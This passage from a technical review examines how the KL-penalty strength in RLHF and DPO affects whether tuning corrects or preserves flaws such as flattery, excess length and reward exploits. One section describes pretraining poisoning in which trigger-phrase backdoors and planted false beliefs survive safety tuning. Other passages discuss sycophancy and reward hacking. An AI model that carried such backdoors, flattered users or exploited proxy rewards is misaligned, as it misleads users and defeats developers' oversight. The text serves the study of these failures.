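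A separate problem is that the preference data may lack comparisons for the prompts that bring out the flaw. The feedback and the penalty both act only on training prompts, so the model's behaviour on other prompts changes only through generalisation. Removing the penalty could therefore make the flaw rarer, make it more common or leave its frequency unchanged.

When the feedback approves of a flaw, the formula for the best policy gives a definite prediction. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer flatters and 0 if it doesn't. Then

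$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(f, r).$$

Lowering β makes flattery more common as long as flattering answers score higher on average than the others. Suppose the supervised policy flatters in 10% of its answers and people prefer flattery three to two. The best policy then flatters in 14% of its answers at β = 1 and 87% at β = 0.1.

DPO can't be tested at β = 0, because the loss is then log 2 for any model. Researchers can instead use a very small β, or remove the reference from the loss and still start from the supervised policy.

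### Reinforcement learning stays close without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how far models move when no penalty ties them to their starting point. They used reinforcement learning with β set to zero and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For comparison, they also used supervised training on correct examples with the same models. Both methods improved the new skill, but reinforcement learning hardly changed the models' scores on unrelated tests, while supervised training lowered them, most sharply in the mathematics runs.

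The difference came mainly from whose answers the models learned from. On the science questions, a method with no reference model that learned only from the model's own correct answers stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did. SimPO also has no reference model, but in this experiment it learned from other models' answers and moved much further. The effect of dropping the reference model can therefore depend heavily on where the training answers come from.

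Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at a particular policy. Among all the policies that always succeed, it is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the model can represent it exactly, that policy is

$$\pi^\dagger(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(\text{success} \mid x)} \quad \text{for successful answers, and } 0 \text{ for all others.}$$

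Training thus removes the failures and keeps the successful answers in their old proportions. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and flatters in half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. If every correct answer earns the reward, the trained model is always right and still flatters half the time, with a divergence of 0.9 nats from the starting model. If only correct answers without flattery earn it, the trained model never flatters, and the divergence is 1.6 nats. In this theory, staying near the starting model preserves flaws that don't affect the reward, but not flaws that make an answer fail.

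A real run may stop long before it reaches this policy, and the proof requires a family of policies with a geometry that neural networks generally lack. The experiments also used checkable answers instead of human preferences, and they measured abilities, not flaws. Still, a process that preserves unrelated abilities would presumably preserve unrelated bad habits too. The language-model runs all set β to zero, so they don't show how much closer a penalty would have kept the models to their starting points.

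### Planted behaviours that outlast tuning

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted known flaws and checked whether later training removed them. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion word pieces, of which 0.1% came from documents meant to teach a bad behaviour. Three of the four behaviours depended on a trigger phrase in the prompt: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt word for word and complying with a harmful request. The fourth, a false belief or a bias towards a product, needed no trigger. The researchers then gave the models supervised training on two collections of helpful and safe answers, followed by DPO with data from the same collections.

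Three behaviours survived both stages. Some models answered every prompt with gibberish when the trigger was present, but were as fluent as models trained on clean data when it was absent. The gibberish survived even when planted text made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data. The bias towards planted beliefs also survived, so the 7-billion-parameter model claimed that California is larger than Texas.

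Zhang and colleagues did not vary β, but the penalty is an unlikely explanation for these results. Ordinary dialogues don't contain the attacker's trigger, so no preference pair compared gibberish after the trigger with a sensible answer. DPO's reference term enters the loss only through the preference pairs, so it did not directly protect the gibberish. The same is probably true of the planted beliefs, since general dialogues rarely compare the areas of California and Texas. Adding a few hundred pairs about the planted behaviour and running DPO at several values of β would test this.

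The planted behaviour of complying with harmful requests did not measurably survive tuning. The tuning data included many such requests with safe answers, and the models may have learned to answer safely even when the trigger was present. But the poisoned models often wrote incoherent text in response to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the usual data, may have been too weak to learn the planted behaviour properly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites a second study, from 2025, in which planted behaviours also survived supervised training and DPO. It notes that the evidence so far concerns what chatbots write, and raises the question of whether a planted action would also survive the training of an agent.

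### Biases that supervised training brings out

A flaw in the supervised model may originate before supervised training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each one separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. If the biases came from the instruction data, models trained on the same data should have had similar biases.

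The models resembled others with the same pretrained base more than others with the same instruction data. The researchers scored each way of grouping the models, and a score close to 1 would mean tight, well-separated groups. Grouping by pretrained base scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Even the best grouping is loose, so the base explains only part of the pattern. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have kept the models closer to their starting point. However, versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned also grouped by pretrained base.

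Many of the biases became visible only after instruction training. One is the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable, which the researchers scored from −1 to 1. OLMo's score moved from 0.04 to −0.32 after training on its own instruction data, and T5's moved from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models' scores still moved in the direction typical of their base model.

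Training here used neither preference feedback nor a reference penalty. The patterns persisted because training started from a particular model and the instruction data weren't designed to correct them. A developer who replaces the supervised policy with a new one, trained from the same base on other examples, may therefore get much the same biases.

### Toxicity that DPO bypasses

In both of those studies, the training data did little to oppose the flaw. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used data that directly opposed a flaw, toxicity. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless in each pair, and ran DPO on GPT-2 medium, a small, old model. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with only a slight loss of fluency.

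The researchers had identified directions in the network's weights that promote insults and swear words when activated. DPO left these directions almost unchanged. Many small changes elsewhere made the network activate them less often. The researchers could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating them, which showed that the model was still able to produce it.

The reference penalty does not explain why the weights survive. It depends only on the probabilities of answers, so a model could erase every toxic direction without increasing the penalty if those probabilities stayed the same. DPO does not push the model to erase them either, once the answers are satisfactory. A brief run that starts from GPT-2 and makes the smallest changes that lower the loss would leave most of the network unchanged at any β.

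The toxicity that remained in the answers is a better candidate for lock-in, because the feedback was clearly against it. It may have remained because of the penalty, the short training run or a mismatch between the training pairs and the test prompts. Lee and colleagues report only one DPO-tuned model, so we can't compare results across values of β to tell these explanations apart.

### Flattery, length and confident error

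Flattery is the flaw most likely to come from approving feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how people favour agreement in comparisons, the reward model learns this bias, and the tuned model then agrees more than before. The paper describes most earlier evidence for this amplification as observational, with several possible causes mixed together. Its remedy prevents preference tuning from increasing agreement with the user's stated view. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects the one closest in KL divergence to what training would otherwise have produced. The condition doesn't require the model to flatter less than it did at the start.

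The 2026 study described earlier, which counted confident errors, did vary β. Weakening the tie to the supervised policy slightly increased those errors, which points to feedback that ignores or rewards confidence as a cause.

Answer length follows a similar pattern. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tuned two 7-billion-parameter supervised models, a Mistral-based model and Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, on about 64,000 preference pairs scored by GPT-4. The Mistral model's answers averaged 205 word pieces before tuning and 359 after DPO with the best β, 0.01. Smaller values of β generally made answers longer because they allowed the marker that ends an answer to become much less likely.

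When the reference was removed from the loss, the average length rose to 745. This increase is weaker evidence about the feedback than it seems. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss without a reference is equivalent to rewarding varied output, which amounts to using a reference that gives every possible text the same probability. Such a reference favours length by itself, because there are vastly more long texts than short ones.

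### Ranking errors at different values of β

Liu and colleagues also counted how many held-out preference pairs the tuned Mistral model ranked correctly. Every run started from the same supervised policy. The last column gives the tuned model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| β | Pairs ranked correctly | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.03 |
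| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.36 |

At β = 0.1, DPO corrected a net 11% of the pairs that the supervised model had ranked wrongly, and at β = 0.005 it corrected 48%. Both runs had the same starting point, so the starting point alone can't explain the difference. The tie to the reference kept many pairs in the wrong order, at least for the length of these runs, as expected from the way DPO's weights fade.

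However, the answers were best at β = 0.01, and at 0.005 the Tulu model broke down completely. These results support the critics' account of ranking errors, but here too, correcting more rankings eventually made the answers worse.

### Changing the reference and keeping the start

Using different models as the starting point and the reference separates the two roles of the supervised policy more directly. Liu and colleagues started DPO from the same supervised models as before and replaced only the reference. One new reference was a better instruction-tuned Mistral model, which scores 20.55 on the same test, and the other was Llama 3 70B, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best result over several values of β.

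| Starting model | Before DPO | Own reference | Mistral reference | Llama 3 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The choice of reference clearly mattered, since the starting model is the same across each row. A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the starting model, and the Mistral reference left Tulu 2 below its original score. Liu and colleagues suspect that the two models have to be similar, but they have no measure of similarity that predicts which pairings work.

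With a helpful reference, the best β rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1. The flattery example shows why a strong tie can be useful with such a reference. Suppose the starting model favours flattery over candour by 90 to 1, but the new reference favours candour by two to one. At β = 1, the pair correcting the flattery starts with a weight of 0.99. When the model is equally likely to flatter or be candid, the weight is still 0.67. It would be about 0.01 at that point if the starting model were the reference. With the new reference, the weight falls to one half only when the model is as candid as that reference.

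In this arrangement the penalty works partly as imitation training, because it pulls the weaker model towards the stronger one. The tuned Mistral model scored 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55, so the preference data may have added little beyond what copying would have achieved. Another run used the Mistral model after DPO, which scored 16.24, as the reference and started training again from the original supervised model. This resembles a reference reset, except that the model in training returns to its starting point. The best result was 16.75, a gain too small to mean much without repeated runs.

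None of this work measured a specific flaw. A suitable test would run DPO twice from the same starting model, once with a flattering reference and once with a candid one, and count the flattering answers afterward. It would then swap the roles of the two models. The count should be higher with the flattering reference if the penalty preserves the flaw, and higher with the flattering starting model if short training does.

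### A reference that lacks the wanted behaviour

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, consider a reference model that almost never gives the desired answer. Developers often distil a large model into a small one by training the small one on the large one's output, and then tune the small model on preferences. Distillation tends to drop rare behaviours, so the small model, which is both the starting point and the reference for tuning, may almost never give a good but unusual answer. Cha and Cho recommend tuning the large model before distilling it.

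They tested the idea with simple models that generate points in a plane. The true data formed eight clusters, the larger model had six, and the distilled one had three or four. The reward favoured points near one target. Over 20 repetitions, tuning before distillation gave higher rewards at nearly every β they tried. Neither a weaker penalty nor longer training closed the gap.

The gap did not shrink as β fell, as it should have if the penalty were the whole explanation. The starting point probably mattered more. The reward is 10 at the target, 0.11 at a distance of 1.5 and almost zero at 3. A model whose points all fall far from the target therefore gets almost no signal about where to move them, and further training doesn't help. Before tuning, the larger model placed more than twice as many points close to the target as the three-cluster model did.

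Cha and Cho also argue that DPO gives negligible weight to a pair whose better answer is very rare under the reference. But every pair starts with a weight of one half, however rare its better answer is. A weight that shrinks during training can explain why DPO leaves such a flaw partly uncorrected, but not why it would fail to start correcting it.

In their language-model test, which used the SmolLM2 family, they trained a 360-million-parameter model on text from a larger one, then distilled it into a 135-million-parameter model. Tuning the 360-million-parameter model before distilling it gave higher rewards than distilling first and tuning the smaller model, under both PPO and DPO. But the two procedures differed in starting model, reference and model size, and β was fixed at 0.7, so we can't tell which of these mattered. The target also wasn't a rare behaviour. The reward came from another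 small model, which the researchers had distilled from the 360-million-parameter model to concentrate on its most likely text, and this favoured the procedure that started from the 360-million-parameter model.

### Several references

A developer can also penalise departures from several models at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) warns that a single reference can bias training towards its own quirks, and derives the best policy for references $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ whose weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one:

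$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \prod_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}.$$

The references combine as a weighted geometric mean. If one favours flattery 90 to 1 and the other favours candour two to one, then with equal weights the combined reference favours flattery by about 6.7 to 1. When people prefer candour three to one, the best policy is evenly split between flattery and candour at a β of about 0.58, compared with 0.24 when the flattering reference is used alone. The developer could therefore keep a stronger penalty and still correct the flaw.

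This works only if the references have different flaws. If two models each favor flattery by 90 to 1, their joint odds are also 90 to 1. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the useful references came from the same family as the starting model, but Itzhak and colleagues found that models built on the same pretrained base tend to share biases. A reference from another family is more likely to lack the flaw, but it may be harder to train against.

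## When one penalty strength can correct a flaw and block an exploit

If the supervised policy is the only reference, β has to be small enough for good feedback to overcome that policy's flaws, yet large enough to stop training from exploiting bad feedback. The odds formula shows when a single value of β can do both.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a weak poem. The supervised policy flatters the user 90% of the time and gives a candid answer almost 10% of the time. One time in a million, it produces an exploit, which is text that the reward model badly overrates. The proxy reward is 0 for flattery, 1 for candour and 2 for the exploit, although the exploit is actually the worst of the three. The table shows how often the best policy gives each answer.

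| β | Flattering | Candid | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 94% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The candid answer peaks at 98% when β is about 0.15 and stays above 90% between about 0.11 and 0.23. So a single β can correct the flaw and block the exploit, but a developer who sets it to a third of the best value gets almost nothing but the exploit.

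Suppose the candid answer is as rare as the exploit, at one in a million. Its share of answers then peaks at about 0.05%, again near β = 0.15, where the exploit already makes up half of all answers.

A chi-squared penalty would not help, and neither would any other divergence built from the ratio of the tuned probability to the reference probability. With any of these penalties, the best policy multiplies the probability of a higher-scoring answer by at least as large a factor as that of a lower-scoring one. So if the candid answer and a higher-scoring exploit start out equally rare, the exploit ends up at least as common.

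### The range of strengths that work

Write $p_f$, $p_c$ and $p_e$ for the reference's probabilities of the flattering answer, the candid answer and the exploit, and $r_f$, $r_c$ and $r_e$ for their proxy rewards. The candid answer is more likely than either of the others when

$$\frac{r_e - r_c}{\log(p_c/p_e)} \;<\; \beta \;<\; \frac{r_c - r_f}{\log(p_f/p_c)}.$$

In the example, this range runs from 0.087 to 0.455. The upper end is high if the supervised policy already gives the better answer fairly often, and the lower end is low if the exploit is much rarer than that answer. The exploit's proxy reward could rise from 2 to about 6.2 before the range disappeared. But if the exploit is as common as the candid answer under the supervised policy, no β can make the exploit less likely than the candid answer after tuning.

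The feedback also has to be right about the common answers. Otherwise, loosening the penalty makes the flaw worse. If the reward model scores flattery 1 and candour 0, the probability of the candid answer falls from 10% under the supervised policy to 4% at β = 1 and 0.07% at β = 0.2.

If the reward model gives flattery and candour the same score, the formula leaves their odds at nine to one whatever β is. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this prediction on answer-checking programs that accept some wrong answers. Such a program gives an accepted wrong answer the same reward as a correct one, so the best penalised policy should keep the two in their original proportions.

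One experiment used a tiny network, with about 100,000 parameters, trained on 64 multiplication problems with only 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before training, the wrong answer held an average of 12.8% of the combined probability of the two accepted answers. After training without a penalty, that share was 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same one, the share averaged 16% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%.

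The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. When a wrong answer is rejected on 63 problems and accepted on one, training lowers its probability on the 63 and, through the shared parameters, on the one where it is accepted. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

In this experiment, a KL penalty did lock in a flaw. When each problem had a different accepted error, a β of 0.3 returned the share of accepted errors to its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Some of that loss must come from ordinary wrong answers, because at β = 0.3 the best policy multiplies the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one by only about 28. The result also depends on the learning rate, since at the two highest rates Li and colleagues tried, training without a penalty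 made these errors more common rather than less.

### One strength for every prompt

The range of suitable strengths can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the chatbot also has to summarise articles. The supervised policy nearly always writes a good summary, but once in 1,000 times it writes a bad one that the reward model scores four points higher. Keeping the good summary more likely requires a β above 0.58, while making the candid opinion of the poem more likely requires one below 0.455. No single β does both, which is the same kind of conflict as in the maze of halls and rooms. At β = 0.45, the candid opinion has a probability of 51%, but the bad summary has 88%. At β = 0.6, the candid opinion falls to 37% and the bad summary to 44%.

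Setting a separate penalty strength for each prompt would solve this. With β = 0.15 for the poem and 2 for the article, the candid opinion reaches 98% and the bad summary stays below 1%. But the developer has to know which prompt needs which strength, and the scores alone don't show this, because a bad summary that scores four points higher looks like a great improvement that the penalty is holding back. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, uses the same odds formula to argue that reward hacking arises only where the proxy ranks samples wrongly. A developer who knew exactly where the proxy was wrong could correct it, so practical methods have to rely on indirect signs of its errors.

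### Setting the strength for each pair

In DPO, changing β for a single preference pair has two effects. If $m'$ is how far the pair's log-odds have moved from the reference towards the preferred answer, the strength of the push on the pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m').$$

When all pairs share one β, the factor of β that multiplies each pair's gradient acts much like a change in the learning rate. When β varies between pairs, that factor determines which pairs dominate. At the start, a pair with β = 0.3 gets ten times the push of a pair with β = 0.03. After both have moved about 10 nats, the pushes are equal, and after 20 nats the pair with the larger β gets only a fourteenth as much. Training therefore corrects a pair with a larger β sooner but also stops earlier, and researchers disagree about which pairs should have the larger β.

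Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave evidence in *β-DPO* that the best penalty strength, β, depends on the data. They compared Anthropic's preference pairs with an altered version in which a small supervised model had written all the rejected answers, so the two answers in a pair usually differed more in quality. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a larger β helped on the altered pairs.

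Their rule gives a larger β to pairs with a larger $m'$, on the theory that these are easy pairs from which the model might learn noise. On a mixture with 40% altered pairs, setting β separately for each pair won only 16.8% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 29.2%. The researchers blame outliers, which received extreme values of β. They therefore average $m'$ over each batch and use one β for the whole batch, which raised the win rate to 34.9%. With 10% altered pairs, the batch version won 57.7% and ordinary DPO 50.2%. A larger fixed β might also have helped on the 40% mixture, since a larger β worked better for the altered pairs.

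Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) did get a per-pair rule to work in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates what the model would do on each pair if β were slightly smaller or larger. It does this without further training, by shifting the model's predictions slightly away from the reference's or towards them. If moving away steadily favours the preferred answer, the method lowers β for that pair. If moving closer favours it, the method raises β, and otherwise it leaves β alone. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

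For answers only one word piece long, the test's estimated log-odds are the current ones plus or minus a small multiple of $m'$, so β falls on a pair if the model has moved towards the preferred answer since training began and rises if it has moved away. The arithmetic is more complicated for longer answers, but Lee and colleagues found that β still tended to rise on pairs with a smaller $m'$. β-DPO does the opposite, and they argue that it failed on individual pairs because it gave confusing ones a weaker push when they needed a stronger one.

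The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. TR-DPO is the version of DPO that resets its reference.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | – |
| TR-DPO, better variant | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

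The gains over DPO are substantial, but the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, not side-by-side runs. The overall level of β also drifts during ε-DPO training, so some of the improvement may come from this drift, which all pairs share. In a separate test on Anthropic's data, TR-DPO moved further from the original reference than ε-DPO and performed worse at the same distance.

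Like FocalPO's weights, both rules depend on how far a pair's odds have moved from the reference, so neither can detect a flaw in the supervised model. If labellers prefer flattery, ε-DPO will tend to loosen the penalty on pairs that favour flattery as the model learns to flatter.

A developer can instead use outside judgement to set β. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, asked three language models to rate how large the difference was between the two answers in each pair, and how confident they were that the recorded preference was justified. The product of the two ratings gave each of about 60,000 pairs a fixed β between 0.03 and 0.3. Pairs with clear and important differences got larger values because the researchers wanted a stronger push on them. By the odds formula, a larger β also keeps the best policy closer to the reference on those pairs.

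With the default way of combining the judges' ratings, the method's length-corrected win rate was slightly below that of DPO with a single tuned β on all three models tested (6.8% against 7.5%, 41.0% against 41.1%, and 34.2% against 34.8%). Giving each pair a random β did worse still, so the judges' ratings carried some information. He and colleagues beat tuned DPO on two of four models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, when they chose the best judge and instructions for each model. But they made those choices using the same test scores they report, which favours their method. The main practical benefit may be not having to search for a β.

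The penalty strength can also vary within an answer. *Se-DPO* (2026) gives each word piece its own β, so the model can depart from the reference at some positions and stay close at others. This weakens the link to DPO's derivation, because the normalising terms no longer cancel between the preferred and rejected answers. *GAW-PO* (2026) keeps a single β but reduces the effect of word pieces in the rejected answer that push the model in the same direction as preferred behaviour. Ordinary DPO did best in a narrow band around β = 0.02 and deteriorated quickly below it, while GAW-PO kept improving as β fell. The test measured average benchmark performance, which is weak evidence about any particular flaw. Still, it suggests that some of the damage at low β comes from punishing harmless words, and that a developer can avoid this damage without tightening the penalty.

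### Penalising only unfamiliar answers

In the poem example, a rule that blocked the exploit and left the other answers alone would make β much easier to choose. With the exploit blocked, the candid answer gets 94% at β = 0.2 and almost 100% at 0.05. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a rule for language models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* by adapting the support constraint from offline reinforcement learning.

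Some methods judge how familiar an answer is by the reward model's training data instead of the supervised policy. An answer that the supervised policy almost never gives can then count as familiar if labellers compared enough answers like it, for instance because a better model wrote them. A penalty tied to the supervised policy would still discourage that answer.

The method, BSPO, works in four steps:

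1. Train the reward model to score answers and also to predict the next word piece in the preference data.
2. During reinforcement learning, check each word piece the tuned model writes against that prediction. A piece with a predicted probability below one in 10,000 counts as unsupported.
3. After an unsupported piece, replace the estimated value of the text so far with a fixed low number, −15 in the main experiments. Otherwise estimate it as usual.
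4. Update the model with PPO, which now makes unsupported pieces less likely.

Because the method checks the probability of each word piece rather than the whole answer, an answer of 100 pieces, each with a probability of 1%, still counts as supported even though its overall probability is only $10^{-200}$. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, training steadily improves the policy until it is the best one within the support.

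One experiment tested whether support predicts the proxy reward model's accuracy by pairing answers from ordinary PPO training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. A larger "gold" reward model provided the true preferences. The proxy agreed with it on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Two repetitions gave 71.6% against 62.3%, and 74.8% against 59.0%. The proxy was therefore more reliable on supported answers, but it still got about a quarter of those pairs wrong.

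Dai and colleagues then tuned a 7-billion-parameter model against proxies of three sizes. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising with the proxy score, whereas most of the other methods eventually over-optimised. They also tried several strengths of KL penalty, but these runs began to over-optimise at distances from the starting model that BSPO passed safely. In the 2022 experiments, changing β only moved a model along a fixed curve of reward against distance. A penalty that depends on what was in the reward model's training data appears to change the curve itself.

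In a further test, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. BSPO's win rate rose from 57.5% halfway through training to 61.5% at the end, while ordinary PPO's fell from 50.8% to 46.8%. The win rate of a method that takes the lowest score from several reward models fell slightly, from 53.2% to 51.8%. No run used a KL penalty, so the test shows that the support rule prevents damage, but not that it beats a well-chosen β.

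BSPO requires tuning the support boundary instead of β, though the boundary seems easier to tune. Thresholds from one in 10,000 to one in a million all worked, while one in 1,000 and one in 10 million slowed the improvement. An exploit made of ordinary word pieces, such as needless length or praise, can pass the test at any threshold. Dai and colleagues also note that the method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that a prompt unlike those in the preference data may have no familiar answer. Like other forms of pessimism, BSPO does not remove a bias that most labellers share.

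### What no penalty can supply

In the version of the poem example where the candid answer and the exploit are equally rare, only new information can fix the problem. If people wrote enough candid examples to raise the supervised policy's rate of candour to 1%, tuning with the best β would raise it to 83%. Or new comparisons might train the reward model to give the exploit a score of 0. In theory, the candid answer would then reach 99.8% at β = 0.05, but a short reinforcement-learning run would probably never produce an answer this rare, so the answer would go unrewarded. A preference pair avoids this if a person or another model writes the candid answer, because the pair provides both a demonstration and a judgement.

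A support rule has the same limit. If neither candid answers nor exploits appear in the reward model's data, the rule blocks both.

When labellers approve of the flaw, demonstrations alone will not remove it. Suppose new demonstrations raise candour from 10% to 50%, but the reward model still scores flattery one point higher. At β = 0.2, preference tuning would reduce candour to 0.7%. A very strong penalty would preserve the improvement, but preference tuning would then hardly change anything else either.

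New feedback is expensive, so it matters which errors a developer corrects first. In their multiplication task, Li and colleagues made the checker accept one wrong answer that was the same for every problem and another that differed from problem to problem. Removing either kind of error corrected the same number of mistakes, but accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the shared error and 90.9% when they removed the varying ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The checker's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching only that number would not have noticed the difference.
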